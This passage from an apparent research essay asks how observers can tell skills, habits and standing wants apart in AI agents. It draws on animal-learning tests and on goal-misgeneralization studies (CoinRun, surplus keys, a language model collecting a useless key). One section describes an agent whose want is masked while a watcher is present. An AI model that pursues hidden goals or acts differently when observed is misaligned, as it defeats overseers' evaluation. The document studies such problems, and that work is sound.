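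Looking inside the system may not help. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's connection strengths which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that most pairs of goals can't be told apart from the inside. They admit that the result may partly reflect the kind of classifier they used. Sorting points into two groups is also a weak example of having a goal, and a classifier given data from the networks as they ran might have done better.

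They also argue that part of a goal can lie outside the agent. A mouse may learn to find cheese while representing only "something yellow", so what it is searching for depends on which yellow things are around it.

They conclude that goal-directedness isn't an objective measure. In their view, a score describes how well a system fits the framework used to model it, not an underlying property of the system. They still consider such scores useful if people state the assumptions behind them, and recommend studying how agents behave in realistic simulations.

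But most of the questions about cheese have answers. An experimenter can offer the mouse mozzarella, feed it first, or let it carry the cheese away, and learn something about the mouse from each trial. The trials can't settle how much of this behavior a mouse must show before it "wants cheese", because that depends on what the phrase means. The argument is therefore stronger against the idea that one score could capture what a system wants than against the idea that there are facts about what it would pursue.

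### Whether anything separates agents from other systems

The granularity problem arises after an observer has decided that a system has some goal. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, which contains the formal proofs for *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether that decision has a basis in the system's behavior. They prove that a policy is the only optimal one for some imagined environment and goal if and only if it is deterministic. A deterministic policy is generally the only optimal one for many such combinations. The result also applies to a rock that does the same thing at every moment, because its policy is deterministic.

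A policy that chooses at random doesn't qualify, because if two actions are both optimal, always taking one of them works equally well. But this changes if the observer assumes that the system has limited resources. McGregor and colleagues use a case from game theory about an absent-minded driver. In a simple version, he wants to leave the highway at the second exit but can't remember whether he has already passed the first. If he always exits, he leaves too early, and if he never does, he misses his turn. If he exits at random with probability q, he succeeds with probability

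(1 − q) · q

which is greatest at q = 0.5, when he gets home one time in four. Among drivers with no memory, tossing a coin is the only best policy. So whether a goal fully explains his random behavior depends on what the observer assumes he is able to do.

McGregor and colleagues conclude that the intentional stance is optional and that observers can usually interpret the same system as an agent in many ways. They doubt that testing whether a system's behavior is optimal for some task can distinguish agents from other systems, even in principle. A stricter criterion might still do so, such as requiring that the goal have a short description.

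Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any such criterion will reflect a choice by the observer. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue it. They then argue that nobody can check any of these conditions without first making a choice that the system doesn't dictate:

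- **Boundary.** A person's stick can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. In an AI system, the observer may or may not include the random number generator.
- **Source of action.** As Kenton and colleagues acknowledged about their own method, the answer depends on which variables the observer puts in the causal model.
- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. The observer needs some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
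- **Adaptation.** A policy that responds to what it sees looks adaptive, but it is also one fixed rule that never changes.

Abel and colleagues call a set of these choices a reference frame. They say their argument is philosophical and that they haven't yet defined frames mathematically or proved the claim.

The term comes from physics, where there are still facts about things that depend on the frame. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometers an hour relative to the ground. Both are true, and anyone can convert one into the other. Abel and colleagues haven't given rules for converting between frames for agency, so it isn't clear which disagreements would disappear once people stated their frames. But changing the frame doesn't change what the system does, so observers who draw the token agent's boundary in different places can still agree on whether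 it will pick up a token on the message task.

They also don't settle how to choose a frame, but they suggest that Dennett's idea of usefulness could become a rule for choosing one. If some frames predict behavior much better than others, the choice is less arbitrary than it first seemed.

### What an observer who controls the environment can learn

Ng and Russell's result concerns a single environment. Amin and Singh ask how much of the ambiguity remains when an observer can watch the same agent in several environments. They distinguish two kinds. *Representational* ambiguity, which they consider superficial, comes from reward functions that make the same behavior optimal in every environment, such as one measured in dollars and another in cents. *Experimental* ambiguity, which the observer can remove, comes from reward functions that make the same behavior optimal in the environments tested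 so far but would make different behavior optimal in others.

One example is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also place a smaller value on another square, y, on the way. By moving the walls, the observer discovers that the agent goes to y if reaching x takes at least 11 steps and reaching y takes no more than 4. The observer now knows that the agent values y, and roughly how much.

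Amin and Singh then imagine an observer who can make any action lead anywhere. She first finds the agent's favorite state with a knockout tournament, in which the agent chooses between the states in each pair. Many pairs can compete in one experiment, so each round eliminates half the candidates. She finds the least favorite state in the same way. She then offers the agent a choice between staying in some state s and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent is indifferent, then on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best,

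R(s) = 1 − α

Suppose the token agent most prefers having a finished bridge and least prefers having nothing. If it is indifferent between having a token and a gamble with a 90 percent chance of nothing and a 10 percent chance of a bridge, then a token is worth 0.1 of a bridge to it. By adjusting α after each answer, the observer halves her uncertainty every time, and she can do this for all the states at once. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.001, she needs about 10 experiments for each of the two tournaments and 10 more for the gambles. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error she accepts.

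The result depends on strong assumptions. The agent must behave optimally in every new environment, the observer must see its whole policy, and the reward must depend only on the agent's current state. The last assumption excludes R_π, which rewards actions, and potential-based bonuses, which reward moving from one state to another. No experiment can rule out zero reward, so Amin and Singh don't require their method to recognize an agent that has it. They also call it unrealistic to expect complete control of an agent's environment.

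They therefore studied a weaker observer who could only build walls in a 100-square maze, where one square was worth 10 points and five others were worth 1 each. After watching the agent in a single maze, even the best of the many methods they tried was off by more than 5 points on at least one square. They report that an effective strategy is to choose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

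Armstrong and Mindermann accept that experiments can remove this sort of ambiguity when the agent is optimal. Their own result shows why that assumption matters, since an agent that overrates tokens by 0.15 would choose the same way in every gamble as an agent that wants them that much. Amin and Singh's result therefore shows that behavior can reveal a goal, but only to observers who already know something about how well the agent pursues goals.

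### Ruling out decisions in advance

An observer may be unable to run any experiments before a system meets a new situation. Bellot and colleagues show that she can still sometimes say what the system won't do. They make four assumptions:

1. The AI acts as if it has a causal model of its environment.
2. In the training environment, that model correctly predicts the effects of every decision.
3. The AI chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to its model.
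4. The observer can see the utility that the AI gets, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose something fixes one of the variables at a particular value, like the second drug in Bellot and colleagues' medical example, which gives every patient the same blood pressure. They prove that the observer can then rule out a decision if and only if some alternative is sure to look better to the AI, meaning that the alternative's lowest expected utility under any model consistent with the data is higher than the first decision's highest.

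In the medical example, 40 percent of the patients in training had the blood pressure that the second drug produces. Treatment 1 worked for all of those patients and treatment 0 for half. The data don't show how the other 60 percent would have done at that blood pressure, so the AI might expect anything from complete failure to complete success for them. The expected utility of treatment 1 could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 to 1, and that of treatment 0 anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Because these ranges overlap, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

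Suppose instead that 90 percent of the patients had had that blood pressure, and that treatment 0 had worked for only a third of them. Treatment 1 would then be worth at least 0.9 and treatment 0 at most 0.4, so the observer would know that the AI won't choose treatment 0. The more often the new conditions occurred in training, the more the observer can predict from the AI's past behavior. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if people tell the AI that blood pressure now works differently, without saying how, the observer can't rule out any choice.

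The fourth assumption supplies the goal, which is much of what an observer of the token agent wants to know. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has adopted a substitute for the intended goal. In their example, when a patient does well by the intended measure, the patient also does well by the AI's own measure at least 90 percent of the time. The lower bound on treatment 1's advantage over treatment 0 then falls from −0.4 to −0.64, where −1 would mean that the observer knows nothing. If she has no idea how closely the two measures agree, the bound falls to −1. An observer can therefore still use behavior to narrow down what an AI with an unknown goal will do, but only if she has some independent reason to think its goal is close to the one she can measure.

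### An incomplete record and a missing fact

The training data in the medical example can't show which treatment the AI will choose for a patient who takes the second drug, but the AI will prescribe something when such a patient arrives. An observer would therefore be wrong to conclude from the data that there is no fact about what the AI would do. Likewise, the token agent's training record fits both a skill and a want, but the agent will either pick up the token on its first message task or leave it.

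The results about zero reward and R_π go further, because they apply even to an observer who knows the agent's whole policy. They show that being optimal for a reward function isn't enough for having a goal, since every policy would then have every trivial goal. Each of the other views adds a requirement, such as a description short enough to be useful, a particular response to new instructions, or an inner state that guides action. People can disagree about which requirement to add, but once they have chosen one, they don't get to decide whether the token agent meets it.

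Experiments could also provide evidence that a system has no definite goal. Suppose the observer in Amin and Singh's tournament finds that the agent chooses a token over a plank, a plank over a ferry ticket, and a ferry ticket over a token. If the agent is optimal, each item must be worth at least as much as the next, so all three must be worth the same. If its choices formed a cycle through all the states, the only reward functions left would be those that give every state the same value. These predict nothing, so the observer would have good reason to stop looking for what the agent wants. She could learn this only from the agent's behavior in new environments, not from ambiguity in the old record.

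## Persistence, substitution of means and changed incentives as tests

An observer who can put an agent in new environments still has to decide what to look for. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several signs that a system is pursuing a goal: it keeps trying when it fails, finds another way when the usual one is blocked, and stops when the result loses its value.

### Where the marks come from

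In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared iron filings with Romeo. The filings fly toward a magnet, but if someone puts a card in between, they only press against it. If someone builds a wall between Romeo and Juliet, he climbs it or finds a way around. Romeo can change his path to reach the same end, whereas the filings' path is fixed, so whether they reach the magnet depends on what is in the way. James took the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means to them as the mark of a mind.

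Edward Tolman, who studied rats in mazes, defined purpose in measurable terms in *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932). He called behavior purposive if an animal keeps trying until it reaches some end and gradually settles on more efficient ways of getting there. An experimenter can record both without knowing what the rat is thinking.

The philosophers Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel wanted a definition that would also cover machines and organs. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, summarizes the two conditions that came out of this work:

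- Plasticity: the system reaches the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths.
- Persistence: if something disturbs the system, within a certain range, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course for the outcome.

A falcon meets both conditions, since it can start from anywhere in a field and adjusts its flight when its prey moves. In Nagel's example, the human body also meets them when it keeps the water content of blood at about 90 percent. Neither condition refers to wanting or aiming. Braithwaite and Nagel hoped to explain goals entirely by causes and effects.

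### What persistence and substitution leave open

In the everyday sense, persistence only means not giving up, so a system stuck in a loop can count as persistent. If someone puts a fence across the token agent's usual path, the agent might walk into it for 200 steps, persisting in the same way as the filings.

Nagel's stricter condition excludes this agent, because it makes no compensating change. But a marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and rolls back if somebody pushes it. Nagel added a further condition to exclude such results of simple physical law, but Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls that condition somewhat obscure. Okasha also points out that people often pursue a goal briefly and then do something else, or give up at the first setback. An agent that gives up may therefore still have wanted tokens.

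Substitution of means is better evidence, since an agent that walks around the fence and through a gate isn't just repeating the same action. But a simple rule can also produce a detour. *Portia* spiders, which hunt other spiders, seem to scan the terrain and plan a route to their prey, even when the route takes them out of the prey's sight. Okasha reports experiments showing that the spider chooses its direction at each moment by a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of vision.

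Even if the detour shows an aim, it may not show whose aim it is. A heat-seeking missile changes course to follow a target that its designers want to destroy. Braithwaite and Nagel's approach attributes the goal to the missile because of how it works now, regardless of what anyone intended. Tugby cites Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener's point that a weapon could be organized to kill people its designer never meant to kill.

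What a behavior tracks can also differ from why it exists. Some freshwater plankton change their depth during the day, which keeps the light around them fairly constant. Experimenters can show this with artificial lamps. Okasha says the behavior probably evolved for another reason, such as avoiding predators. The lamps work as a test because they separate the light from the benefit that normally comes with it.

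Substitution tests also don't show how long an aim lasts. An agent that goes around a fence to get tokens for its bridge may have no interest in them once the bridge is built. To find out, a tester has to change what the tokens are worth.

### Making a reward worthless

Animal psychologists needed a test of this kind to settle a dispute about why trained rats act as they do. Early in the twentieth century, Edward Thorndike proposed that a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and whatever the animal did in it. On this account, a trained rat presses a lever because the box triggers pressing. Tolman thought the rat presses the lever because it expects food. Nelson (2006) recounts in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* that psychologists made little progress on the question for most of the century because they lacked experiments that could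 distinguish the two accounts.

Outcome devaluation tests whether behavior changes when its outcome loses value. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. They then paired one of the foods with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, so that the rats came to avoid that food. When the rats were given the lever again, this time with no food delivered, they pressed less if the illness had followed the food they had worked for than if it had followed the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference.

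The test was run without food because pellets could have taught the rats directly that pressing now led to something nasty, and even a habit might then have weakened. To press less, the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that this food is bad. A rat acting on habit would keep pressing even though it would refuse to eat the food.

A version with two levers controls for a general loss of appetite. Each lever produces pellets of a different flavor, and the experimenter devalues only one flavor. A general loss of appetite would reduce pressing on both levers, whereas a rat that knows what each lever does should avoid only the lever that produces the devalued flavor.

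The designers can devalue tokens in two ways. They can make tokens buy nothing, as on the message task, which sets the tokens' usefulness b to zero but leaves any extra value w they have for the agent. Or they can make the tokens themselves unattractive, for example by repeatedly putting tokens in the agent's bag and deducting points for them, without letting it practice picking them up. If the agent learns from this, w should fall too. A standing want would survive the first treatment but not the second, while a habit would survive both. The rat experiment can distinguish a want from a habit because it is closer to the second treatment.

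### How long training has to last to make a habit

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* summarizes Adams's 1982 finding and its replications as showing that animals respond to devaluation after moderate training but not after overtraining.

Later experiments found that long training does not always produce a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was playing. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, they still pressed less once the pellets became unappealing. Rats that could earn pellets throughout long sessions, without a tone, had formed habits after about 360 rewarded presses.

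One difference was that the rats with the tone earned a pellet during only about half of the tones. When Bouton and his colleagues let other rats earn one during every tone, with the same total number of pellets, those rats formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to their behavior when its result becomes predictable. Predictability didn't matter when the signal was a lever sliding into the box, perhaps because rats notice that more easily. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, 13 rats responded to devaluation after one session but lost that sensitivity within six.

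Other results don't fit a steady progression from goal to habit:

- Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained groups of 10 or 11 rats for 2, 8 or 16 days, then gave the 16-day group 15 more days of training and a second test. Rats responded to devaluation in the middle stage of training, but not in the initial or late stages.
- In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that pressed for alcohol still responded to devaluation after at least 100 sessions, though individual rats varied.
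- In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, mice with long training kept pressing for a devalued reward, but they licked less and checked for it less often.

The mice show that a single animal can perform one action out of habit and another for its result, so "habit" and "goal-directed" describe particular actions. Dickinson argued that whether an action becomes a habit depends on whether the animal still experiences more reward when it does more and less when it does less, rather than on the amount of training in itself. The token agent always picked up every token, so by the end of training it no longer experienced what happens when it leaves one. If artificial policies form habits for the same reason as rats, which may not be true, its training was well suited to producing a habit.

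Bouton reports that unexpected rewards or a change of surroundings can make a habitual action goal-directed again. Testing a subject in a new place might therefore remove the habit the tester was looking for.

### When the animal doesn't know

A rat can also fail the devaluation test because it hasn't learned that the food is now bad. Nelson describes a 1980 experiment in which Adams checked for this. After five days of training and injections of lithium chloride, rats pressed as often as a comparison group when no food came. When Adams brought the pellets back, the rats pressed less than the comparison group. They had learned to dislike the pellets, so their earlier pressing looked like habit.

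*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) found that rats can fail to adjust an early action in a sequence when the reward loses its value. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to pull a chain and press a lever, half in one order and half in the other. After one session with sugar water as the reward, eight rats received lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, immediately. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to link the illness to the sugar. The next day, without sugar, the first group did less of the action just before the reward, but no less of the earlier action.

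In a second experiment, all the rats received lithium chloride immediately. Half of them then tasted sugar again before the test, and these rats also did less of the earlier action. Balleine and colleagues conclude that rats may need to experience how bad the sugar now tastes before they stop taking the earlier steps toward it. Robert Rescorla had found devaluation effects without this extra tasting, but Balleine and colleagues think the actions in his experiments came closer to the reward.

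A tester who announces that tokens are useless may face the same problem. The agent might read the new sign correctly but still start down a long route toward a token until it has held a useless one. Testers can give it this experience separately, as Balleine and colleagues did with the sugar.

### Breaking the link between action and result

*Contingency degradation* leaves the reward as good as ever but makes the action unnecessary for getting it. One can measure how much a press matters by the difference

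ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

Suppose a rat gets a pellet with probability 0.1 in any second when it presses, and never otherwise, so ΔP is 0.1. The experimenter then adds free pellets with probability 0.1 in every second without a press. A press still brings a pellet as often as before, but ΔP is now zero. A rat that presses to get pellets should slow down, while one that presses out of habit could continue because food still follows pressing.

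An omission schedule goes further by making ΔP negative. The rat gets food if it doesn't press, and each press cancels or delays the food. Nelson cites work from 1971 in which such a schedule sharply reduced responding under some conditions.

Dickinson later combined the two tests into a definition, under which a goal-directed action must depend both on whether the animal currently values the outcome and on whether the action causes it. Okasha considers the second requirement too strict, since an animal could act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn a new causal relationship. For the token agent, contingency degradation would mean giving it the tokens whatever it does, which can reveal a habit but does little to distinguish a skill from a want.

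### A habit that looks like a plan

Devaluation provides one informative test after weeks of training. The *two-step task*, which researchers first used with people, was meant to provide hundreds of such tests. It distinguishes *model-based* choice, in which the agent works out where each action is likely to lead, from *model-free* choice, in which the agent favors actions that were rewarded before.

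*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the design. A participant chooses A or B. A usually leads to state *a* and B to state *b*, but on a random 30 percent of trials each leads to the other state. In either state, the participant then chooses between two options whose reward probabilities drift slowly between 0.25 and 0.75.

The informative trials are the ones with an unusual transition. Suppose a participant chooses A, lands in *b* and gets a reward. A participant who just repeats what worked will choose A again, while one who plans will switch to B, because B usually leads to *b*.

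Akam and colleagues simulated agents of both kinds and found that planning hardly helped. The planner got a reward on 55.7 percent of trials and the model-free agent on 55.8 percent, while choosing at random would have earned 50 percent. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found that planning brought no advantage in this task. Since animals may not bother with a strategy that doesn't pay, Akam and colleagues studied a simpler version. Each action leads to its usual state 80 percent of the time, and each state has one option. One state pays off with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2, and they swap every 50 trials. While *a* is the good state, choosing A pays off with probability

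0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

and choosing B with probability 0.32. In this version the planner got a reward on 64.9 percent of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4 percent.

But the simpler version also made it easier to mistake other agents for planners. Even the ordinary model-free agent appeared to respond to unusual transitions, which it could not take into account. This happened because the agent was likely to repeat the correct action when it strongly preferred it, and correct actions also produce more of the trials after which a planner would repeat its choice. Akam and colleagues removed the false signal by including in the analysis whether each choice had been correct.

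A better imitation came from an agent that used the last result as a cue:

- After a reward in *a*, choose A.
- After a reward in *b*, choose B.
- After no reward in *a*, choose B.
- After no reward in *b*, choose A.

This agent never predicts where its action will lead. It learned its responses by model-free trial and error and could then follow them as a habit. Yet after an unexpected reward in *b* it switches to B, as a planner would. Akam and colleagues told the two apart by examining the effect of earlier trials. A planner's choice depends on the last several trials, with older ones mattering less, whereas this agent's choice depends only on the last one.

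That check can't distinguish planning from a more sophisticated habit. Another agent combined many recent results to estimate which state was currently good, then followed a fixed rule of choosing A if it was *a* and B if it was *b*. It earned about as much as the planner, and older trials influenced its choices similarly. Akam and colleagues could still distinguish the two by comparing how probable each model made the recorded choices, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, while people usually do about 200 trials.

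They therefore suggest changing where the actions lead. If A now usually leads to *b*, a planner that keeps track of this will choose B when it wants to reach *a*, while an agent with the fixed rule will still choose A and usually end up at *b*. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* reports a version of the task that includes such reversals to block these habits. In *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, a cue signals to participants that a reversal has happened.

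With enough practice, an agent might learn a separate response for every combination of good state and direction. To rule out habit, a tester therefore needs a situation that the subject hasn't practiced. If the token agent's training included fences with gates, walking through a gate may be one more habit. Even if the agent does plan, its planning doesn't distinguish a skill from a want, because an agent can plan its way to tokens for the sake of a bridge.

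### What the three accounts predict for the token agent

The table applies the accounts to changes the designers could make. As before, b is a token's usefulness on the current task, k is the cost of fetching it, and w is its extra value to an agent with a standing want. "Habit" here means the simple habit of picking up tokens on sight.

| Change | Skill | Standing want | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
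| The agent knows that tokens are useless | Leaves them | Collects them if w > k | Collects any in view |
| A fence blocks the usual route to useful tokens | Finds another route if the tokens are worth it | Finds another route, and accepts a longer one | Keeps trying the usual route, or stops |
| A better method needs no tokens | Uses it and leaves the tokens | Uses it, but still collects tokens if w > k | Collects any in view |
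| The task is finished | Stops | Continues if w > k | Continues while tokens are in view |
| Each token carries a charge c | Collects if b > k + c | Collects if b + w > k + c | Collects at any charge, at least at first |

The largest charge an agent accepts shows whether it has a want and how strong that want is. With b = 0.2, k = 0.1 and w = 0.15, a skilled agent accepts a charge of up to 0.10 for a token on the bridge task, and an agent with the want accepts up to 0.25. On a message task, the skilled agent accepts no charge, and the agent with the want still accepts up to 0.05. A detour works like a charge because every extra step loses points. A habit may weaken after a few charges, so the agent's first encounters with them are the most informative.

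An agent may collect useless tokens out of habit, and its skill might be enough to explain how it gets around a fence. A tester can combine the two tests by putting useless tokens behind a fence with an unfamiliar way around it. We would expect the agent to go and get them only if it wants them.

### Working out the odds

Some invented probabilities show how much the combination helps. Suppose the tester initially considers the three accounts equally likely. She thinks an agent with only a skill would gather useless tokens with probability 0.05, perhaps by mistake, and that an agent with a want or a habit would do so with probability 0.9. If the agent gathers them, the probability that it has a want becomes

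0.9 / (0.05 + 0.9 + 0.9) ≈ 0.49

The probability of a habit is the same, and only about 3 percent remains for skill.

She then blocks the way to the useless tokens and leaves an unfamiliar route open. She expects an agent with a want to take it with probability 0.9, and an agent with a skill or a habit to take it with probability 0.05. If it does, she multiplies again:

(0.49 × 0.9) / (0.03 × 0.05 + 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.05) ≈ 0.94

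| | Skill | Want | Habit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the tests | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After it gathers useless tokens | 3% | 49% | 49% |
| After it takes a new route to them | 0.3% | 94% | 5% |

This calculation treats the two results as independent evidence, which may be wrong. If a skilled agent gathers useless tokens because it believes that messages need postage, it will go around the fence for the same reason. The probability that it takes the new route, given that it gathered tokens before, might then be 0.9 instead of 0.05. The probability of the want account would then be 90 percent instead of 94. If the mistaken belief was also fairly likely to begin with, so that a skilled agent would gather useless tokens with probability 0.3, the want account would end at only 72 percent and the skill account at 24. Repeating the two trials wouldn't help, because an agent with this belief would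 act the same way each time. A better test would be to let the agent deliver a few messages without tokens and then see whether it still collects them.

### Insurance, inability and masked wants

An agent may also collect tokens that it correctly believes are useless now, in case it needs them later. If it can keep a token until the next task and thinks the token will be useful there with probability q, a purely skilled agent should pick it up when

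q · b > k

With b = 0.2 and k = 0.1, the agent needs a chance of more than one in two. If the penalty for fetching the token is only 0.01, anything above one in twenty is enough, so an agent that picks up useless tokens when the penalty is small may just be cautious. To test for this, the designers can make all tokens disappear at the end of the message task and make sure the agent knows this. An agent that collects tokens as insurance should then stop, while one with a standing want for tokens should continue. The designers could also vary q and see whether the agent collects more when later tasks are less predictable.

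Failure to collect the tokens is ambiguous too, because the agent may want them but be unable to reach them. If it doesn't take the new route to the useless tokens, the tester should put useful tokens behind the same fence. An agent that takes the route for useful tokens but not for useless ones has shown that it can find the way. If it takes the route for neither, the fence has tested its ability. Inability can also lead an observer to infer the wrong goal. Tugby discusses Douglas Ehring's example of a bird of prey that tries to kill its prey but regularly misses and only wounds it. An observer judging by results might conclude that the bird's goal is to wound.

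One want can hide another. Suppose the token agent has w = 0.15 and k = 0.1, but someone is watching the yard and the agent values not being seen wasting time at 0.08. It would gain 0.15 by collecting a useless token but lose 0.18 (0.1 + 0.08), so it leaves the token on the ground. Its want for tokens hasn't changed, and it would collect the token if the watcher left.

Philosophers have studied the same problem for *dispositions*, such as being fragile or soluble. On a simple account, something has a disposition if it would respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Tugby sets out the counterexamples to this account and applies them to goals.

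A *fink* removes the disposition just as the test begins. C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a device that cuts the power the instant anything touches it. The wire is live until it is touched, but no current would flow into whatever touched it. Tugby's equivalent is a cat crouching at a mousehole. The cat's crouching is aimed at catching a mouse, even though the cat would lose interest if one appeared, because its owner would immediately offer it salmon.

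An *antidote*, or mask, leaves the disposition in place but prevents its effect. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to start a chain reaction, and boron rods prevent this by absorbing the radiation without changing the uranium. The watcher in the yard masks the agent's want in much the same way. A *mimicker* produces the effect without the disposition. David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile, but when it is struck, the sound annoys someone nearby so much that he tears the dish apart. Likewise, an agent with no interest in tokens might collect them on every message task because a person in the yard praises it for tidying up.

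It is hard to repair the definition by saying that the agent wants tokens if it would collect them when nothing interferes, because, as Tugby explains, this condition is hard to make precise. Nobody can list everything that might interfere, and if "interferes" just means "stops the agent from collecting tokens", the definition says only that the agent would collect them unless something stopped it. He suggests taking seriously the idea that a system's having a goal is a real property that explains what the system would do, and doesn't consist in what it would do. This fits the view of a goal as an inner structure better than the view of it as a pattern in behavior. Someone who holds the pattern view could reply that masked wants are part of a larger pattern, since the agent does collect tokens when nobody is watching.

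A tester can work without a complete definition, but she needs to allow for masks when she interprets a negative result. With the probabilities above, an agent that leaves useless tokens on the ground is 83 percent likely to have only a skill and 9 percent likely to have a want. If she thinks a stronger want would, half the time, keep an agent that wants tokens from collecting them, the figures become 61 and 32 percent. She can learn more by removing the masks she suspects one at a time, for example by sending the watcher away, extending the deadline or switching off the rival reward, and seeing whether the agent goes back for the tokens.

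## What tests of trained AI systems have found

The token agent is imaginary, but researchers have given real agents a similar test. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play a maze game with keys and chests, following a suggestion by Matthew Barnett. The agent picks up a key by walking over it and opens a chest by reaching it with a key, which is then used up. It earned a reward for each chest it opened, but not for collecting keys.

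### Surplus keys

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so it could use every key it found. They then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. They don't report how many surplus keys it collected.

Each detour cost the agent something, because the training used a discount of γ = 0.999 per step. Opening a chest 50 steps late therefore multiplies its value by

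0.999^50 ≈ 0.95

A loss of 5 percent is small, so k, the loss from fetching a key in the earlier rule, was low. Even a weak want for keys could explain the detours.

An agent with only a skill should have left the surplus keys alone, unless it expected to find more chests. The tested agent may have expected more, because chests had never run out in training. If it didn't, collecting the surplus keys suggests a want or a habit.

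The top right corner of the game screen shows the keys the agent already holds, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them. This suggests a habit of moving toward things that look like keys, since the agent had nothing to gain from keys it already held. But an agent that wanted keys and mistook the display for part of the maze would have done the same.

A program generated the mazes, so the agent wasn't repeating a memorized route. But it had practiced reaching visible keys in many mazes, so finding the way to a key may have been part of a well-learned response. Placing surplus keys behind an unfamiliar obstacle would have been a better test. Outcome devaluation, the test used on rats, wouldn't have worked without further training. The network had no memory of earlier moments and stopped learning once training ended, so it couldn't have discovered during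 a test that keys had become bad.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses a later version of the game to compare the intended goal with a substitute that rewards keys as well as chests. In mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent pursuing the substitute still opens chests eventually, but it collects keys earlier than it should. The two goals therefore produce similar but not identical behavior in such mazes. A want for keys could show in the order of the agent's actions even when every key is useful.

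### A value estimate that didn't guide the agent

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is relevant to the view that a goal is an inner structure. In the game CoinRun, an agent crosses a level full of obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right end. When the experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at a random spot in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced this failure.

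The network had two outputs. The policy chose the actions, and the critic estimated how much reward was still to come. The training method used the critic's estimates to improve the policy. These estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Someone looking inside the network for what the agent valued might have concluded that it wanted to reach the wall.

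To check, the experimenters made the wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall, but the agent passed through it all 114 times it got there. "Move right" described its behavior better than "reach the wall". The critic had shaped the policy during training but didn't choose the actions afterward, so its estimates were a poor guide to what the agent would do.

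Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization partly by behavior. A system must earn little reward in the new environment, and Orseau and colleagues' comparison must favor describing it as an agent rather than a device. Langosco and colleagues tested this definition on grid paths generated by simple rules. The agent description got a probability of 0.9999 for paths that always led to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. The comparison can therefore distinguish a system that capably goes to the wrong place from one that is lost, but it doesn't show whether the first system would keep going there if the trip became harder.

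### A language model and a useless key

Arghal and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, in small grids. The model saw the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time toward a goal. In one kind of grid, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key. It reached the goal in every run, and 98.7 percent of its moves were optimal.

The experimenters then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs and made few non-optimal moves, but 75 percent of those went toward the key.

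The 75 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a mistake would lead toward the key by chance. In an open grid, a random step brings the model closer to a given square at most half the time, so 75 percent suggests the key attracted it. But if the key and the goal lay in opposite directions, almost any wrong move would have gone toward the key.

A third kind of grid had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 percent of runs, compared with 75.5 percent in matching grids without a key. However, slightly more of its moves were optimal with the key (76.0 percent against 74.3). With about 100 pairs of runs, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Arghal and colleagues don't report how often the model took the same path when there was no key on it.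 If it already preferred that path, the key explains less of the 67.3 percent.

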